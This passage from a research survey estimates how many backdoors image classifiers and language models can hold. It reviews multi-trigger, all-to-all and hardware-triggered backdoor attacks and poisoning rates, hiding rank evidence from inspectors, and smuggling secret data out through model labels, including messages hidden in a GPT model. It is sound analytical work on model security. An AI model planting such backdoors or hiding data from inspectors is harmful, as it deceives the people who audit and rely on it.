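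All ten backdoors have the same target, so they do not test whether an attacker can choose each backdoor's target freely. A variant that makes the network confuse two people comes closer to testing this. The attacker deletes the difference between the two people's average vectors, which sends both to the same place, and then stretches the space slightly to tighten the merged cluster. Zehavi and colleagues merged four pairs in one network, including Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson and Barack Obama with Elon Musk. Success rates were between 97.9% and 99.1%, and clean accuracy was 98.98%. Per backdoor, merging two people reduced accuracy about twice as much as hiding one.

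An inspector could count the backdoors directly, because each deletion lowers the rank of the last matrix (the number of independent directions it can produce) by one. Zehavi and colleagues also describe how to hide this evidence by filling each gap with a combination of the layer's inputs that did not affect the original matrix's output.

### Backdoors that depend on the graphics chip

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers that label a chosen picture correctly on one graphics chip and wrongly on another. Their method could install only about four such backdoors in one model. The backdoors rely on rounding errors, which differ between chips because chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. In one example, a sum that should equal 1 came to 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on a newer one.

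The attacker first adjusts the weights until the two highest class scores for the chosen picture are almost tied, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. Then the attacker reorders some of the model's additions, or flips five bits in the weights, and looks for a version in which rounding differences make one class score highest on one chip and the other class score highest on another. The search discards any version that retains less than 95% of the original performance.

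For a single picture, the attack worked in about 94% of attempts or more on almost every pair of chips, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their performance. Möller and colleagues then repeated the attack with two to five pictures at once, chosen at random from ImageNet. The success rate fell with each added picture but stayed above 50% up to four pictures, beyond which the attack was ineffective. If an attempt counts only when all its pictures flip, some decline is expected, but the measured decline was steeper than independent chances would produce, since four chances of 95% give 81%.

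Hardware backdoors need more precision than the backdoors in the earlier experiments. A network that has learned a trigger can score the target class well above the others. Suppose the target leads by 10 whenever a checkerboard is present. If learning another backdoor shifts the scores by 0.1, the checkerboard still works. A hardware backdoor needs the lead to be smaller than a rounding error, so the same shift destroys it. Each additional picture needs its own near-tie between scores, and the adjustments that create one near-tie upset the others because they all change the same weights. Möller and colleagues attribute the decline to this conflict and to the need to preserve the network's ordinary performance.

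A learned trigger also works on pictures the network has never seen, since the same internal feature is used for all of them. A hardware backdoor works on only one picture, and unrelated pictures share no such feature. The two kinds also differ in how well they survive further training. A single step on clean data left at most 6% of the hardware backdoors working. Ten learned triggers with a shared target still had an average success rate of 80% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned their network on 500 clean images.

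So a limit of about four applies to near-ties found by this search, which ran for six rounds however many pictures it had to handle. The same architectures may have room for many more backdoors of another kind. Li and colleagues installed ten triggers in ResNet-18, one of the three architectures that Möller and colleagues attacked.

### How many mechanisms are inside

A network can have fewer separate backdoor mechanisms than inserted triggers, as may have happened in the same fine-tuning experiment. Eight of the ten triggers still worked at least 83% of the time after fine-tuning, but the checkerboard's success rate fell from 100% to 28% and its perturbed copy's from 100% to 19%. Because these two similar triggers were the only ones to weaken so much, they probably rely on the same internal features. If so, the ten triggers used at most nine separate mechanisms.

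The count can err in the other direction as well, because a network may respond to triggers that nobody inserted. Li and colleagues blended four of their triggers into one and trained a network only on the blend, which reached a success rate of at least 90%. The photo filter, one of the four ingredients, then worked by itself 53% of the time, and the warping 21%. (Language models can pick up unintended triggers too.)

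Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that backdoor training inevitably produces such extra triggers. A network compresses a picture into a much smaller set of internal features, so many different changes to the picture can shift those features in the same way. They measured the shift caused by the original trigger by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of triggered images. Moving a clean image's features in that direction raised the probability of the target from about 7% to nearly 100%.

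They then searched for new triggers. For each picture, they changed the pixels in 200 small steps to raise the target's score and push the features along the measured direction, moving no colour value by more than an eighth of its range. On CIFAR-10, these triggers produced the target in 92% to 100% of cases. A defence called BAN cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, but newly computed triggers still worked 74% to 87% of the time.

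It is less certain whether these new triggers use the old backdoor, because small computed changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, searching for any change that produced the target, without using the measured direction, succeeded just as often, at 94% to 100%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone does not identify the mechanism, which is why they added the direction to the search. But at one point they define the backdoor's region as all features that the last layer assigns to the target class, which includes the features of genuine members of that class. Pushing a picture in that direction may therefore activate the backdoor, or it may only make the picture start to resemble the class.

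A network with one inserted backdoor and thousands of alternative triggers still has one independent backdoor. Each alternative trigger is computed for a single picture, and all of them lead to the target that the attacker had already chosen, so they add no link whose target someone could choose separately. They matter more for repair, because a defender who has disabled the known trigger can't assume that the behaviour is gone.

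### How far ten backdoors can be extrapolated

The experimenters happened to choose seven and ten triggers. None of them kept adding learned triggers until the network failed, so their results are lower bounds on how many these networks can hold.

Clean accuracy was about the same with one trigger and ten, but it may still fall with larger numbers. Li and colleagues' ten single-trigger networks ranged from 91.7% to 93.7%, so the 0.2-point gap between one trigger and ten is well within the variation between networks. If each backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, ten would lower it by half a point, too little to distinguish from that variation, while a hundred would lower it by five points.

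Collisions between triggers may become a problem sooner. Ten triggers form 45 pairs, one of which collided in the random-target experiment, and a hundred triggers form 4,950. The more triggers an attacker borrowed from earlier papers, the more likely it would be that some looked alike, so an attacker who wants a trigger for every class has to design the whole set to be distinguishable.

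## One trigger for every class, up to six thousand classes

An attacker who wants to make a classifier assign any picture to any class needs at least one trigger per class. The simplest plan is to give each class its own patch and poison the training set with all of them. Doan, Lao and Li (2022) argued in *Marksman Backdoor* that, under this plan, both the success rate and clean accuracy "will be significantly degraded" as the number of target classes grows. If they were right, a classifier's saturation point would usually be lower than its number of classes.

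### The measurements behind the claim

Doan and colleagues tried the plan on four image datasets, the largest being Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They poisoned either 10% or 50% of the training images. Success rates are in percent, and losses of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset (classes) | Success, 10% poisoned | Accuracy lost | Success, 50% poisoned | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
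| Handwritten digits (10) | 29.8 | 1.4 | 99.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 48.7 | 0.7 | 99.0 | 5.8 |
| Traffic signs (43) | 37.6 | 3.1 | 99.3 | 5.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 95.1 | 5.2 |

With 10% poisoning most of the backdoors failed, and with 50% they worked but clean accuracy fell. Neither result is good evidence that the networks had run out of capacity. Limited capacity can't explain the low success rates, because the same architectures reached 95% or more when they had more poisoned examples. At 50% poisoning, the attack took half the training images out of the clean data and gave them wrong labels. A single trigger might lower clean accuracy just as much at that rate, but the comparison doesn't include a single-trigger network. The loss also didn't grow with the number of classes, as it was 5.8 points with ten classes and 5.2 with two hundred.

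In the Marksman attack, a second network takes a picture and a target class and generates a faint noise pattern to add to the picture. This network trains alongside the classifier, so the two adapt to each other. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. With suitable triggers, the classifiers could therefore respond to backdoors for all 200 classes.

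Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, had also found in preliminary experiments that poisoning with many triggers hurt both attack success and clean accuracy. They instead left the classifier's parameters unchanged and attached a tiny network that takes a patch of 4 by 4 pixels as input. A trigger is any patch with exactly five dark pixels, which allows 4,368 triggers, and the attacker can pair each class with any of them. The extra network has 32 neurons and about 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a widely used image classifier. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for every class without affecting clean accuracy. It adds capacity instead of using the classifier's spare capacity, but the size of the extra network gives an idea of how little is needed.

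### Coded patterns and random patterns

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum aimed to target all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet collection (ImageNet-1K) with as few poisoned images as possible by giving similar classes similar triggers.

To make the triggers, they ran 25 pictures of each class through an existing classifier and recorded its internal features. They compressed these features to 30 numbers chosen to separate the classes well. Each class then got a 30-bit code, in which a bit is 1 if the class's average on the corresponding number is above the average over all classes, and 0 otherwise. They drew the code as a grid of black and white squares in the top left corner, covering 3.8% of the picture.

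The triggers for two breeds of dog might differ in only two or three squares, while those for a dog and a lorry differ in many. If 5,000 poisoned images are spread over 1,000 classes, each class has only five, but all 30 squares appear in every image. The network can therefore learn what a white square in each position means from the whole set.

For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a grid of randomly coloured squares, in the same place and of the same size. What a network learns about one random grid is no help with the next. The results for a ResNet-18, in percent, were:

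| Poisoned images | Per class | Coded: success | Coded: clean accuracy | Random: success | Random: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1 | 68.94 | 0.1 | 68.94 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5 | 68.92 | 2.1 | 68.89 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7 | 68.91 | 100 | 69.43 |

The same network trained without backdoors had a clean accuracy of 68.49%, slightly lower than that of any of the six poisoned networks. The differences are presumably due to chance variation between training runs.

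The last row for the random patterns is the most direct test of Doan and colleagues' claim, and it is evidence against it. One ResNet-18 held 1,000 unrelated patches, one for each class, with no loss of clean accuracy. The other two networks with random patterns provide little evidence about such losses, because their backdoors hardly worked. The 100% is an average over all the classes, but Schneider and colleagues report that random patterns worked either almost perfectly or not at all.

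The targets of these 1,000 backdoors could presumably also have been chosen freely, because each pattern was drawn without regard to its class. Recording which pattern goes with which class takes about 8,500 bits, and a ResNet-18 has more than 11 million parameters, so nothing suggests that the network was near its capacity.

### Why the random patterns failed on 4,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues then moved to larger collections, with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes, and a larger network, ResNet-101. They used 12,000 poisoned images each time:

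| Classes | Poisoned images per class | Share of training set | Coded: success | Random: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

On 4,000 and 6,000 classes, the random patterns did no better than guessing. This result alone doesn't show that the network saturates somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 backdoors, because doubling the number of classes also halved the number of examples for each. On ImageNet-1K, where the number of classes stayed at 1,000, success rose from 2.1% to 100% when the poisoned images per class went from five to eight, so three per class would probably have failed on 1,000 classes too.

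The coded triggers worked 92% of the time on 4,000 classes, so a ResNet-101 can tell thousands of patches apart and act on them. This also suggests that it had too few examples to learn thousands of unrelated patches.

The timing of the learning fits this explanation. On ImageNet-1K, the network learned the coded patterns gradually from the start. It learned the random patterns only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, or fit the peculiarities of individual training images. Schneider and colleagues stopped training when accuracy no longer improved or overfitting began, so the network may not have learned a pattern with only a few examples by then.

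The poisoned share of the training set also fell as the classes increased, but it is a poor predictor of success. Random patterns failed on 1,000 classes with 0.39% of the training set poisoned (five images per class), but succeeded on 2,000 classes with 0.40% (six per class), though in a larger network. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same for single backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the training data grew from 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text).

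Testing whether 4,000 random patterns fit would require at least eight poisoned images per pattern. That is a minimum of 32,000 images, which is less than 0.6% of the training set. Because the experiment fixed the total at 12,000, it doesn't establish an upper limit on how many patterns the network can hold, and its success with 2,000 is a lower bound. The evidence for that bound is also incomplete, because the paper's table of clean accuracies covers only ImageNet-1K. Schneider and colleagues write that all their models matched pre-trained versions, but also that no pre-trained versions exist for the three larger collections.

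Eight poisoned images per class are not always enough. When Schneider and colleagues blended the random grids faintly over the whole picture instead of stamping them in a corner, eight per class gave a success rate of 0.1%. In the *Marksman* experiment on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, poisoning 10% of them gave 50 images per class, and the patches had no effect. With 250 per class, they worked 95% of the time. The minimum depends on how easily the network can detect the trigger, and an experimenter has to find that minimum before interpreting a failure as a sign of saturation.

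### Thousands of backdoors or one rule?

The coded network for 4,000 classes has thousands of backdoors if each link between a trigger and a target counts as one, but one experiment suggests that they aren't separate. Schneider and colleagues gave 100 classes of ImageNet-1K a single poisoned image each and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number increased, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. It mattered little how many of the other classes were poisoned. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate was 73% when they were spread over the 900 other classes and 68% when they were concentrated in 100 of them. When the triggers were random patterns, poisoning other classes did not help.

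Five images per random patch had almost no effect, so a single image can teach the network little about an unfamiliar patch. Most of the success on those 100 classes must come from the network having learned elsewhere how to read the squares. The coded triggers are therefore closer to one rule with thousands of outputs, like the digit-shifting backdoor in *BadNets*, than to thousands of independent backdoors. They fall short on free choice, because a class's features determine its code, and on causal independence, because the poison for one class strengthens the backdoors of others.

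Two further tests could strengthen this explanation. One is to leave some classes without any poisoned images and see whether their codes still work, as they should if the network learned purely a rule. The other is to shuffle the codes among the classes, which keeps the same patches but breaks their connection with the features. If success with two images per class then fell from 80% to about zero, the rule would account for nearly all of that success. With eight images per class, the shuffled codes might well work, as the random patterns did, which would mean the network had learned them as separate links.

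The rule doesn't work equally well for every class. Even with 5,000 poisoned images, the success rate was 100% for the median class but 0% for the worst. Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 bits are too few to give all 1,000 classes distinguishable codes. Overly similar codes may also have contributed to the drop to 47% on 6,000 classes. The number of poisoned images per class can't fully explain that drop, because the smallest ImageNet-1K experiment also used two per class and reached 80%. But the two experiments used different networks and different classifiers to produce the codes, which may also explain the difference.

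One trigger can also have a different target for each class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, stamped the same white square on 0.2% of CIFAR-10, or 100 images. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time when the square always meant the same target, but 43.8% of the time when the target depended on which of the ten classes the picture came from. Both attacks used the same number of poisoned images, so the second had only about ten examples for each class. Assigning similar classes to the same target, and choosing a target unlike them, raised success on CIFAR-100 by an average of 16.4 points.

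### Later attacks on every class

Later attacks mostly try to make the triggers invisible. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from codes like Schneider and colleagues', but with 50 bits instead of 30, and links classes whose codes differ in fewer than five bits. A separate network uses these links to generate a faint noise pattern for every class, so that linked classes get related patterns. With eight poisoned images for each of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, the backdoors in a ResNet-18 worked 93.8% of the time on average. Clean accuracy was 69.70%, compared with 69.71% without backdoors. Of the 1,000 backdoors, 884 worked at least 80% of the time and 45 worked less than half the time.

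Lin and colleagues also removed the links, so the patterns could no longer reinforce one another. Success fell from 91.3% to 15.1%, while clean accuracy stayed the same. When they allowed the patterns to be more visible, the unlinked ones worked 83.9% of the time, so a clearer trigger can largely make up for the missing links. Too many links also lowered success. It fell to 77.6% when they linked classes whose codes differed in up to nine places, which they attribute to interference between the triggers. Longer codes raised success, from 83.8% with 40 bits to 95.3% with 60.

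Learning one trigger helps the network learn the others, so each trigger can be harder to learn when there are fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same method reached only 72%, despite using about 31 poisoned images per class, nearly four times as many as on ImageNet-1K. Lin and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the small number of classes, though CIFAR-10's images are also much smaller.

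*FFCBA* goes further in tying each trigger to its target. The attack leaves all labels unchanged, so a trigger for "goldfish" can appear only on training pictures of goldfish, and the network has to learn the trigger even though the goldfish is enough to predict the label. The attack therefore uses noise that carries the target's features more strongly than the picture does. With 0.4% of the training images poisoned, the average success rate was above 99% on each of three datasets, which have 10, 90 and 100 classes. On the ten-class dataset, CIFAR-10, the rate was above 99% for every class. Clean accuracy fell by 0.01 to 1.85 points.

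However, the attacker can't choose the targets freely. Noise that tends to make the network classify a picture as a goldfish, for example, would be a poor trigger for "lorry". Part of the effect also occurs without a backdoor. On the 100-class dataset, the same kind of noise fooled two networks trained without poisoned images 27% and 30% of the time, so a 99% success rate for such triggers overstates what the poisoning added.

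Among these later attacks, *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on freely chosen targets. The attack divides the image into small blocks and assigns each class one block in one colour channel, where it hides a faint pattern. Nothing about a class determines its block, so the network has to learn a separate association for each class. In a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the attack had an average success rate of 99.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points to 86.7%. In a VGG19, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

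The size of the picture limits how many targets the design can have. Each block is 12 pixels wide and needs a gap of the same width, so a 256-by-256-pixel picture has room for ten rows of ten blocks, and three colour channels bring the total to 300 triggers. The much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10 have room for 12 triggers.

### A decline with plenty of examples

In one experiment success fell even though each trigger kept about the same number of examples. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, trained a network to identify 5,994 people by their voices. The triggers were clicks from everyday objects such as pens and keyboards, each linked to a different speaker:

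| Triggers | Poisoned recordings per trigger | Average success | Lowest success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,062 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 92.14% |
| 5 | 1,007 | 83.7% | 79.3% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 1,015 | 72.3% | 53.8% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 1,035 | 75.4% | 53.2% | 91.56% |
| 50 | 414 | 66.0% | 50.3% | 91.05% |

With a success threshold of 80%, this network already fails at five triggers, whereas a ResNet-18 held a thousand. A shortage of examples can't explain the failures at up to twenty triggers. Confusion between clicks was also rare, with at most 0.35% of triggered recordings producing a different trigger's target.

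Fortier and colleagues suggest that some clicks make better triggers than others, which would explain the wide spread and why twenty triggers did slightly better than ten. This explanation is less convincing for the drop from one trigger to five. If the network with five triggers reused the click from the network with one, as the paper's numbering implies, that click's success rate fell from 97.5% to at most 90.3%, the highest of the five. Competition between backdoors may therefore have caused part of the decline. The loss of clean accuracy is easier to explain, because the poisoned share of the training set rose from under 1% with one trigger to almost 17% with twenty.

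## Filling a network until it saturates

The image classifiers in the experiments so far either had capacity left or failed for other reasons. Researchers who study data theft have come closer to filling one. They train a classifier on its ordinary task and, at the same time, on tens or hundreds of thousands of artificial images with arbitrary labels that encode secret data. An attacker later recovers the data by showing the classifier the same images.

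### Labels for single images

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains a classifier on private data using someone else's code. The computer has no outside connection, so the code can't send the data anywhere, but it can hide some of the data in the classifier by adding artificial images to the training set. Each image is black except for one or a few pixels, whose brightness comes from a formula the attacker knows. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker generates the same images again, submits them and reads the hidden data from the labels the classifier returns.

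The network has less to learn from such an image than from a trigger. A checkerboard trigger has to work on any picture, so the network must detect it whatever the background and let it override the rest of the picture. An artificial image has no background, and the attacker always submits the exact image used in training. Under Manoj and Blum's definition of memorization capacity, it would be an extra set with one member. A network can therefore probably hold far fewer backdoors than artificial labels. The labels are still a good test of whether an attacker can choose targets freely, because they are effectively random.

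Song and colleagues used residual networks, a standard type of image classifier. The CIFAR-10 network had 460,000 parameters and a clean accuracy of 92.89% without artificial images:

| Ordinary task | Parameters | Artificial images | Bits per image | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 460,000 | 49,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 460,000 | 98,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
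| Telling men from women | 460,000 | 170,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Recognising 530 people | 500,000 | 110,000 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.88 |

The last column gives the bits of arbitrary information stored per network parameter. A label drawn at random from c possibilities carries log₂ c bits. With ten classes, a label could carry 3.32 bits, but Song and colleagues encoded every four bits in two CIFAR-10 images, so each image carried two bits. The larger CIFAR-10 network therefore stored 98,000 × 2 = 196,000 bits in 460,000 parameters, or about 0.43 bits per parameter.

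These sums assume the attacker reads every label correctly, which seems to be nearly true. The secret data were pictures with brightness values from 0 to 255, reduced to 16 levels. Rounding down to those levels would by itself cause an average error of 7.5. The measured error was 7.6 with 49,000 images and 8.05 with 98,000.

On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of artificial images doubled the loss of clean accuracy. If a loss of one point is tolerated, the network would saturate somewhere between 49,000 and 98,000 labels. The network that classifies people as men or women learned many more labels and lost less accuracy, but it stored less information because each label had only two possible values. When Song and colleagues tried to put more than four bits into each label of the 530-person network, training no longer converged.

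They also compared networks of different sizes, with between 16 and 112 filters (small pattern detectors) in the last convolutional layer. Each network learned to tell men from women in photographs and to reproduce the labels of 11,000 artificial images. Accuracy on ordinary faces was about the same at every size, but the smaller networks reproduced far fewer of the artificial labels. Measuring only accuracy on ordinary faces would not have revealed that the smaller networks were running out of capacity. However, all the networks trained for 100 passes through the data, so some of the small ones may have needed more training rather than more capacity.

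An attacker who can edit the parameters directly can store much more. Song and colleagues overwrote the last 18 of the 32 bits in every parameter of the CIFAR-10 network with encrypted data, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points. This stored more than forty times as much information as training on artificial images did. But these bits barely affect the network's output, and only someone with the parameter file can read them. A backdoor has to change the output, so the figures for artificial images are the relevant ones.

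### Spare parameters and stored digits

In *Co(ve)rtex* (2023, revised 2024), Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues set out to measure how much a network can store in this way. They first estimated the number of spare parameters by pruning, which means repeatedly deleting the parameters with the smallest values until accuracy falls. They tested LeNet-5, a small classifier for handwritten digits with 61,000 parameters, and ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million. On handwritten digits, LeNet-5 kept almost all its accuracy after losing more than half its parameters, and ResNet-50 did so after losing up to 95%. By this estimate, LeNet-5 has more than 30,000 spare parameters and ResNet-50 has about 22 million.

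The number of prunable parameters, which Al Mamun and colleagues treat as an upper limit on storage, is only a rough guide. A parameter can hold more than one bit, and the experiment with overwritten bits shows that even parameters in use have room for more. But an attacker who acts through the training data can't choose which parameters to change, and the network needs some of its capacity to recognise the artificial images.

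To fill the networks, Al Mamun and colleagues gave each artificial image a random digit from 0 to 9 as its label. Song and colleagues had used one copy of each image, which stored little in a network as small as LeNet-5, so Al Mamun and colleagues made 20 versions of each with slightly different pixel brightness. In an improved method, they started with five versions and added more only for the digits the network got wrong. They also trained an image generator on the ordinary data and used its output as extra clean examples, so that artificial images didn't outnumber clean ones.

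With either method, LeNet-5 stored 20,000 digits and returned 97.3% of them correctly. The fixed method needed 400,000 artificial images and lowered clean accuracy by 3.53 points, while the improved method needed 133,305 and lowered it by 2.04. Since the stored information was the same, at least 1.49 points of the fixed method's loss came from the training method rather than a lack of capacity.

The wrong digits reduce the amount of information, by more than their 2.7% share, because the attacker doesn't know which ones they are. If a share e of the digits is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other nine values, each digit carries

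log₂ 10 − H(e) − e log₂ 9 bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is the information the attacker would need to locate the errors, and e log₂ 9 is the information needed to correct them. For LeNet-5, e is 0.027, which gives 3.322 − 0.179 − 0.086 = 3.057 bits per digit. Multiplying by 20,000 gives about 61,100 bits, or 1.0 bit for each of the 61,000 parameters.

### One network at 10% and at 88%

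Al Mamun and colleagues also stored 900,000 random digits in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 10.16% with the fixed method, about the same as guessing, and 88.16% with the improved method.

Judging by the fixed method alone, 900,000 digits would seem far beyond the network's saturation point. With the improved method, the same architecture can store them and still do most of its ordinary work. Both networks learned from about the same number of artificial images, so some parameter values serve both purposes, but the first training run did not find them.

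Al Mamun and colleagues suspect the difference comes mainly from the balance of the training data. With at least one artificial image for each of the 900,000 digits, artificial images outnumber CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary ones by at least 18 to 1. If the network trains on batches of 128 images, a typical batch contains about seven ordinary ones, and the other 121 largely determine how the parameters change. With enough generated images to restore an even balance, half of each batch trains the network on the ordinary task.

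They present this explanation as speculation, and the experiment doesn't rule out others. The two methods also distribute the artificial images differently, and generated pictures might help as additional training data. An accuracy so close to chance could also mean that the first run failed. Running the fixed method with generated images would separate these explanations. Under all of them, the apparent limit comes from how the network was trained, not from how much it can hold.

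The improved method also lowers accuracy. In another experiment in the paper, a ResNet-50 without stored data had a clean accuracy of 94.57%, so 88.16% is a loss of more than six points, and neither network would meet a one-point tolerance. If the network returned every digit correctly, it stored 900,000 × 3.322, or about 2.99 million bits. Across 23.5 million parameters, that is at most 0.13 bits per parameter, much less than in LeNet-5. A smaller load of nine compressed photographs of faces lowered accuracy by less than one point, and 99.9% of their data came back intact.

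*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) also reports accuracy losses that are not proportional to the amount stored. It describes classifiers trained to output stored pictures piece by piece. The trigger is an artificial image whose markings specify which picture to output and which part of it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attacker reads the 100 class scores as the brightness of 100 pixels. A vision transformer with 21.3 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 71.4% without stored pictures, 61.9% with 2,000 and 62.2% with 5,000.

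The accuracy loss more likely comes from training one network for two conflicting jobs than from stored pictures crowding out the ordinary task, since the additional 3,000 pictures did not lower accuracy further. The training objective also multiplied errors on stored pictures by 100, which would make the conflict worse. The stored pictures' similarity to the originals did fall, from 0.977 to 0.915 on a scale where 1 means identical. A convolutional network with 27.6 million parameters reached only 0.827 with just 100 pictures, so the number of parameters alone does not predict how much a network will store.

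### Patches on ordinary pictures

A second attack in *Co(ve)rtex* is much closer to a real backdoor. Al Mamun and colleagues wanted artificial images that an inspector would not notice, so they put small patches on ordinary pictures, using ten patch patterns and eight possible positions. The stored digit depends on the patterns, their positions and the class of the picture underneath, but not on the particular picture, so the attacker can read the digit with a picture the network has never seen.

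With two patches per picture, there are 28 pairs of positions and 100 combinations of patterns, which makes 2,800 triggers. Each trigger has a separate, freely chosen target for each of the ten classes, so there are 28,000 places to store a digit.

Each digit here has eight possible values, or three bits:

| Network and ordinary task | Digits stored | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Bits per parameter, at most |
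|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2,880 (text) | 98.74% | 96.61% | 0.14 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 9,000 (text) | 99.18% | 97.15% | 0.004 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 28,000 (random) | 94.57% | 93.70% | 0.004 |

LeNet-5 stored at most 2,880 × 3 = 8,640 bits in 61,000 parameters. The true figure is lower, because the network returns some digits incorrectly and text is partly predictable. Random data was slightly harder to store. In LeNet-5, random messages of similar length reduced clean accuracy by up to 2.66 points.

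In all three networks, clean accuracy fell and errors became more frequent as the message grew. The decline wasn't perfectly regular. In another run, AlexNet (7 million parameters) lost 1.17 points when it stored a 10,058-digit picture, less than it lost with 9,000 digits of text. ResNet-50 lost less than a point using every two-patch combination, so the triggers ran out before the network was clearly full.

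Reading a digit once from a new picture is the same as an ordinary test of a backdoor's success rate. The attacker can also read it from several pictures and take the most common answer. With a message of 2,000 digits, the share of correct digits was as follows:

| Readings per digit | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
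| 50 | 87.5% | 95.7% | 97.8% |

The first row gives the average success rate over all the links. The last row shows roughly how many links work more often than they produce any particular wrong answer. In LeNet-5, about one link in eight still gave the wrong digit after 50 readings, so those links had failed and were not just unreliable. An attacker recovering data can repair some of these errors by storing check digits and trying the network's second most common answer, but neither method helps someone who needs a particular backdoor to work.

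For a similar loss of clean accuracy, LeNet-5 held about seven times as many digits with artificial images as with patches. Al Mamun and colleagues stored 1,260 digits in LeNet-5 with each method and then deleted parameters. The digits stored with artificial images disappeared before ordinary accuracy fell much, while those stored with patches declined along with it. Further training on clean data also erased the digits from artificial images faster than those from patches. Both results, and perhaps the difference in capacity, make sense if the network stores artificial images largely in parameters that the ordinary task doesn't need, but uses many of the same parameters for patches and ordinary pictures.

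Estimates of how many backdoors fit are therefore too high when they come from artificial images, by a factor of about seven in this one small network. The factor for a large network is unknown because nobody has filled one with patches. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that learned 1,000 random patches, but it stored less than 0.001 bits per parameter.

### How much language models store

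Al Mamun and colleagues also hid four megabytes of messages in a GPT model with 117 million parameters. Secret queries bring up secret responses, much as they do with fingerprints. The model returned 96.3% of the text correctly, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 19.25 to 19.29. Four megabytes is 32 million bits, or 0.27 bits per parameter, but the messages probably hold several times less information than that, because the encryption in the paper's example replaces each letter with a fixed symbol, which leaves the text as predictable as English.

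Other researchers have measured storage in language models directly, with no attacker and no ordinary task to protect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, in *Physics of Language Models*. Each person's details contain about 48 bits of information, not counting the name. The sentences varied, so the models had to learn the facts and not just the wording.

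*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used sequences of random tokens instead. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to pretrained language models, either updating all the parameters or training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model that stays fixed.

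Two other recent experiments used smaller units. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to learn a random label for each short input. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of 100 zeros and ones and counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of it correctly.

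| Experiment | Stored material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
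| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of zeros and ones | 0.5 to 1 |

Song and Ye's random labels are the closest match to the artificial images. By that standard, LeNet-5 at 1.0 and the 530-person face network at 0.88 were about as full as networks of their size can get. The larger CIFAR-10 network was about half full, and the ResNet-50 with 900,000 digits was at most one-sixth full. The comparison is rough because image classifiers and transformers are built differently.

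Long sequences may give higher figures because the network can recall hundreds of stored bits after recognising one opening, whereas with separate labels it has to recognise a new input for every few bits. If so, a backdoor that makes a language model produce a long fixed text uses the model's parameters more efficiently than one that changes a single label.

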